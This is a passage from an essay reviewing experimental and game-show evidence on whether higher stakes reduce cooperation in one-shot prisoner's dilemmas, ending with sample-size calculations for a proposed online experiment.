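In nearly all of these experiments, each person saw only one amount. Yamagishi, Li and colleagues (2016) showed each person several amounts in an actual prisoner's dilemma and found that the amount had a very large effect on cooperation (*Moral Bargain Hunters Purchase Moral Righteousness When it is Cheap*).

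The first experiment involved 479 non-student residents of the Tokyo suburbs, aged 20 to 59. Each player received 300, 800 or 1,500 yen (about $2.50, $6.70 and $12.50) and either kept it or gave it to a partner, who received double. At every amount, an altruist would give the money if they valued a yen for their partner at more than half a yen for themselves (an α above 0.5). Each person played nine games, each with a different partner. In three games both players chose at the same time, in three the person moved first, and in three they moved second and said how they would respond to either choice.

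When both players chose at the same time, 84.6 percent cooperated at 300 yen, but cooperation fell steeply as the amount rose. Of the people who kept their 1,500 yen, 74.6 percent had given away their 300 yen. These figures imply that at least 39 percent still cooperated at 1,500 yen, and probably not many more, since few people would keep 300 yen and then give away 1,500.

Simple errors can't account for a rate so far above 50 percent, and simple altruism can't account for the fall.

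Everyone played for the amounts in rising order, which is a weakness because someone who had already given away 300 and then 800 yen might have felt that they had done enough. In a second experiment, 162 students at Hokkaido University therefore played 30 games for 100, 200 or 400 yen in random order, with a new partner each time and without seeing any results between games. Cooperation again fell strongly as the amount rose, so the order can't be the whole explanation.

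The two experiments also make it unlikely that players stopped cooperating above a fixed amount in yen. The students cooperated 45 percent of the time on average. In the Tokyo experiment, the 48 players under 25 cooperated 47 percent of the time, although their amounts were three to four times larger. If players had a fixed limit, the students should have cooperated much more often, because two of the students' three amounts were below the lowest amount in Tokyo. With only 48 young people in the Tokyo sample, the comparison could have missed a difference of up to about 10 percentage points, but players seem to have judged each amount mainly against the others they were offered.

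In a third experiment, 434 of the Tokyo residents played a single game, with nothing to compare it to. They could give away any part of 1,000 yen, in steps of 100, and the partner again received double. On average they gave 32 percent. This is a share of the money, so it isn't directly comparable with a percentage of people who cooperate. Forty people gave everything, 151 gave nothing and the other 243 gave part of the money. The table shows how those who gave everything and those who gave nothing behaved in the first experiment when both players chose at the same time.

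| Choice in the single 1,000-yen game | People | Cooperated at 300 yen | Cooperated at 800 yen | Cooperated at 1,500 yen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave everything | 40 | 90.0% | 90.0% | 82.5% |
| Gave nothing | 151 | 71.5% | 49.0% | 24.5% |

The people who gave everything barely changed their behavior as the stakes rose, as one would expect if they cared a lot about their partner. The behavior of those who gave nothing is more puzzling. In the single game they did not give even 100 yen, yet most gave away 300 yen in the other experiment, and about a quarter gave away 1,500.

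Yamagishi and colleagues call such people "moral bargain hunters". In their view, many people like to think of themselves as good and treat a generous act as evidence that they are. Someone who sees only one amount can't tell whether being generous is cheap or expensive. Someone who sees all three can get the same evidence by giving up 300 yen, and keep the 1,500. If this is right, cooperation should change very little when each person sees only one amount and that amount varies between people, because the guilt of keeping the money grows with the amount.

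The players in Tokyo changed partners every time, which counts against another explanation the researchers considered, that players took a small risk first in the hope of building trust for the larger games. That can be a sensible strategy in prisoner's dilemmas played twice. In *Starting Small*, Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson (2016) found that players of such games discovered for themselves that it was better to make the second game's stakes larger than the first's. The stakes also mattered to people moving second, who couldn't be exploited because their partner had already cooperated. At 300 yen, 81.8 percent of them returned the cooperation, including 59.9 percent of those who refused to return it at 1,500.

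The more serious objection is that people who see several amounts may compare them. A person who plays the same game for 300, 800 and 1,500 yen can easily guess that the researcher wants to know whether the amount matters. Gächter and colleagues had the same problem with relative payoffs, where a larger temptation payoff made a difference only among people who saw several games.

Yamagishi and colleagues concede that the design may have made players more conscious of how their choices looked. They reply that people who care about being good also choose between larger and smaller sacrifices in ordinary life, so the effect would be an artefact only if most people didn't care about being good. This is a fair defence of the finding as a fact about people, but it doesn't help much in predicting a one-shot game on MTurk or Prolific, where a worker usually sees a single payoff table and can't choose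 a good deed that takes less sacrifice.

Some evidence suggests that the size of the stakes can matter even when people don't compare different amounts. Novakova and Flegr (2013), in *How Much Is Our Fairness Worth?*, gave 524 Czech biology students a questionnaire about dividing amounts from about $1 to $10,000. The students proposed to give away smaller shares of larger amounts, and this pattern was much the same whether they answered about one amount or several. But they might divide real money differently from how they said they would on a questionnaire.

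Letting players compare games with different stakes does not always produce a large effect either. Schneider and Shields's students also played several games each, and cooperation fell by only 6 points when the payoffs rose fivefold, the same increase as from 300 to 1,500 yen. But their games differed in more than the stakes, so the students may have been less aware of how much money they gave up by cooperating.

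### Television game shows

Television companies have run something similar to a prisoner's dilemma for thousands of dollars with hundreds of people, which no university could afford to do. List (2006), in *Friend or Foe?*, studied 117 pairs of contestants on the American show of that name. Each pair built up a pot, which averaged $3,705, by answering trivia questions, and then each player secretly chose "friend" or "foe". Two friends split the pot, a foe who met a friend took all of it, and two foes left with nothing.

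Half of the 234 players cooperated, and the size of the pot had a negligible effect on whether they did. In nearly a quarter of the games both players defected by choosing "foe", and those pairs lost almost $100,000 in total.

Oberholzer-Gee, Waldfogel and White (2003), in *Social Learning and Coordination in High-Stakes Games*, studied all 630 contestants and found that about 45 percent cooperated. Among the 36 players whose pot was the minimum of $200, 61 percent cooperated. Above $200, the cooperation rate showed no clear relationship with the size of the pot, although some pots exceeded $10,000.

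A player whose partner cooperates gives up half the pot by cooperating too. The median pot among cooperators was $2,700, so Oberholzer-Gee and colleagues reason that half of these people would have felt guilt worth at least $1,350 if they had cheated a cooperative partner. If that guilt were worth a fixed amount, fewer people would have cooperated as the pots grew, so the researchers conclude that it must grow roughly in proportion to the money. Yamagishi and colleagues suppose much the same for people who see only one amount.

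However, pairs who knew more trivia stayed in longer and played for more money, and knowledgeable people may differ from others in how much they cooperate. The British show *Golden Balls* is better in this respect because its jackpot depended largely on luck. The two finalists drew five balls at random from eleven. Some balls contained cash, and each "killer" ball divided the money collected so far by ten, so the jackpot could be anything from a few pounds to a fortune. The finalists then chose "split" or "steal", which had the same consequences as "friend" and "foe".

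Van den Assem, van Dolder and Thaler (2012), in *Split or Steal?*, analysed the choices of 574 finalists. The median jackpot was £4,300 and the largest was £100,150. Overall, 52.8 percent chose to split. Among the 94 people playing for £500 or less, 73.4 percent did. The rate dropped to about 45 percent for larger jackpots, with no detectable further decline above £1,500.

The fall occurs at an unusual level of stakes. Contestants treated five hundred pounds as small change, although it was more than the typical British worker earned in a week and far more than anyone wins in an online experiment. Van den Assem and colleagues call such sums "big peanuts". Contestants had just heard the host announce how large the jackpot could become, often tens of thousands of pounds, and a few hundred looked trivial by comparison.

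The researchers tested this idea by looking at the largest jackpot that had been possible before the draw. In the early episodes, contestants playing for the same amount were more likely to split if the possible jackpot had been larger. The researchers estimated that doubling the possible jackpot raised cooperation by over 12 percentage points. The effect disappeared in later episodes, perhaps because contestants had by then watched the show and knew what a normal jackpot was. As in the Japanese experiments, people seem to have judged an amount by comparing it with other amounts.

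Burton-Chellew and West (2012), in *Correlates of Cooperation in a One-Shot High-Stakes Televised Prisoners' Dilemma*, also found more stealing at larger stakes, and more splitting when the possible jackpot had been larger. Half of their 286 contestants split. Their data came from the first three series of the same show, so their study is a check on the other team's analysis but adds little independent evidence. Van den Assem and colleagues reported that cooperation rose with the stakes on a similar Dutch show.

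These shows make it hard to believe that people cooperate only because the sums are tiny. If a partner is equally likely to split or steal, a player gains £1,075 on average by stealing a £4,300 jackpot instead of splitting it. The logit model fitted to MTurk would predict essentially no cooperation with that much to gain, but about 45 percent of contestants cooperated when playing for jackpots of that size.

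Still, the television games differ from an online prisoner's dilemma in ways that probably raise cooperation. Most importantly, defection is only weakly dominant, meaning that it never pays less than cooperating but sometimes pays the same. If the partner steals, a contestant gets nothing either way, so a selfish player who feels certain that the partner will steal may as well split and look good.

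It also takes less kindness to cooperate in these games. If q is the probability that the partner splits and J is the jackpot, splitting costs a player qJ/2 on average. It brings the partner J/2 if the partner splits and J if the partner steals. An altruist therefore splits if

α > q / (2 − q).

At even odds the threshold is 0.33, compared with 0.43 in the MTurk matrix. The threshold doesn't depend on the jackpot, J, so altruism can explain why cooperation stayed level at large jackpots but not why it was so much higher at small ones.

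The contestants also talked to each other before choosing. Slightly more than half of the *Golden Balls* finalists explicitly promised to split, and those who did were about 31 percentage points more likely to split. People may not want to break a promise they have just made in public. Hearing a promise didn't make the other finalist more likely to split. Finalists were about 21 points less likely to split with someone who had tried to vote them off the show in an earlier round.

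A television audience also gives even a selfish contestant a reason to cooperate, because friends, employers and strangers might see them cheat someone. Van den Assem and colleagues point out that an audience could have the opposite effect, since contestants don't want to look foolish on television. If contestants value their image at a roughly fixed amount, they should cooperate when that costs them a few hundred pounds and reconsider when it costs thousands. Cooperation would then fall as the stakes rise, as it did on *Golden Balls*, but an anonymous worker on Prolific has no public image to protect.

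Finally, the producers chose the contestants. For *Golden Balls*, they auditioned applicants and looked for a good mix of characters. On *Friend or Foe?*, contestants had some say in choosing their partners, and List found more cooperation between people who had picked each other. The overall cooperation rates on both shows are close to those on MTurk, but the match may be a coincidence, because the settings differ in many ways, some raising cooperation and others lowering it.

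### The missing online experiment

The most direct test would randomly assign each online worker to play the same one-shot prisoner's dilemma for one of several amounts of money. A limited search of the research literature, including work from 2025 and 2026, found no such experiment. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* varies the size of the payoffs, but its players are language models. Changing the scale shifted one model's cooperation rate by up to 64 percentage points, and the rates of different models often shifted in opposite directions, so these results can't be used to predict what people would do.

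Yamagishi and colleagues' review describes a laboratory experiment by Clark and Sefton that raised the stakes in a sequential prisoner's dilemma. First movers cooperated about as often, but second movers became less likely to return a partner's cooperation. Horton and colleagues compared games whose payoffs differed tenfold, but the players differed too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the stakes.

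Snowberg and Yariv had over two thousand MTurk workers in their two samples. When they halved the pay, cooperation rose by 1 percentage point, with a margin of error of about 4 points. This result is compatible with both the logit model, under which cooperation should have risen by 3 or 4 points, and the altruism model, under which it should not have risen at all. The two samples were also four years apart, so other things may have changed between them.

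A standard formula gives the number of people a proper test would need. If p₁ and p₂ are the cooperation rates at low and high stakes, each group needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

In the sample-size formula, the 1.96 limits the chance of finding a difference when there is none to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real one. To detect a fall in cooperation from 47 to 37 percent, a study needs about 380 people in each group, or 760 in total. For a five-point fall, it needs about 1,550 in each.

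Inattentive players raise the number of people needed, because they click at random whatever the stakes. If 17.5 percent of players are inattentive, as Rigotti and colleagues estimated for Prolific, a ten-point fall in cooperation among the rest becomes a fall of about 8 points overall, and each group needs roughly 560 people. If 55 percent are inattentive, as they estimated for MTurk, the overall fall is 4.5 points and each group needs about 1,900. Larger stakes might also make people more attentive, so the experiment should include check games to separate that effect from a change in how attentive people choose.

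Many online experiments are far smaller. *Group size effect on cooperation in one-shot social dilemmas* compared a two-player and an eleven-player prisoner's dilemma on MTurk, with 75 people in one condition and 78 in the other. It found less cooperation in the eleven-player game, but an experiment of that size would detect a ten-percentage-point effect of stakes only about one time in four.

If 560 people played the $0.70 matrix and another 560 played for ten times as much, the bonuses would come to less than $3,000, so cost is not the main obstacle. The experimenters would have to pay every participant for their choice, since a one-in-ten chance of payment would undo most of the increase. They would also have to advertise both versions identically, so that workers keen on money couldn't pick the better-paid one.

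A much smaller experiment could test the simplest error model. The model predicts such a steep fall in cooperation when payoffs are ten times larger that about 60 attentive people in each group would usually be enough to detect it.
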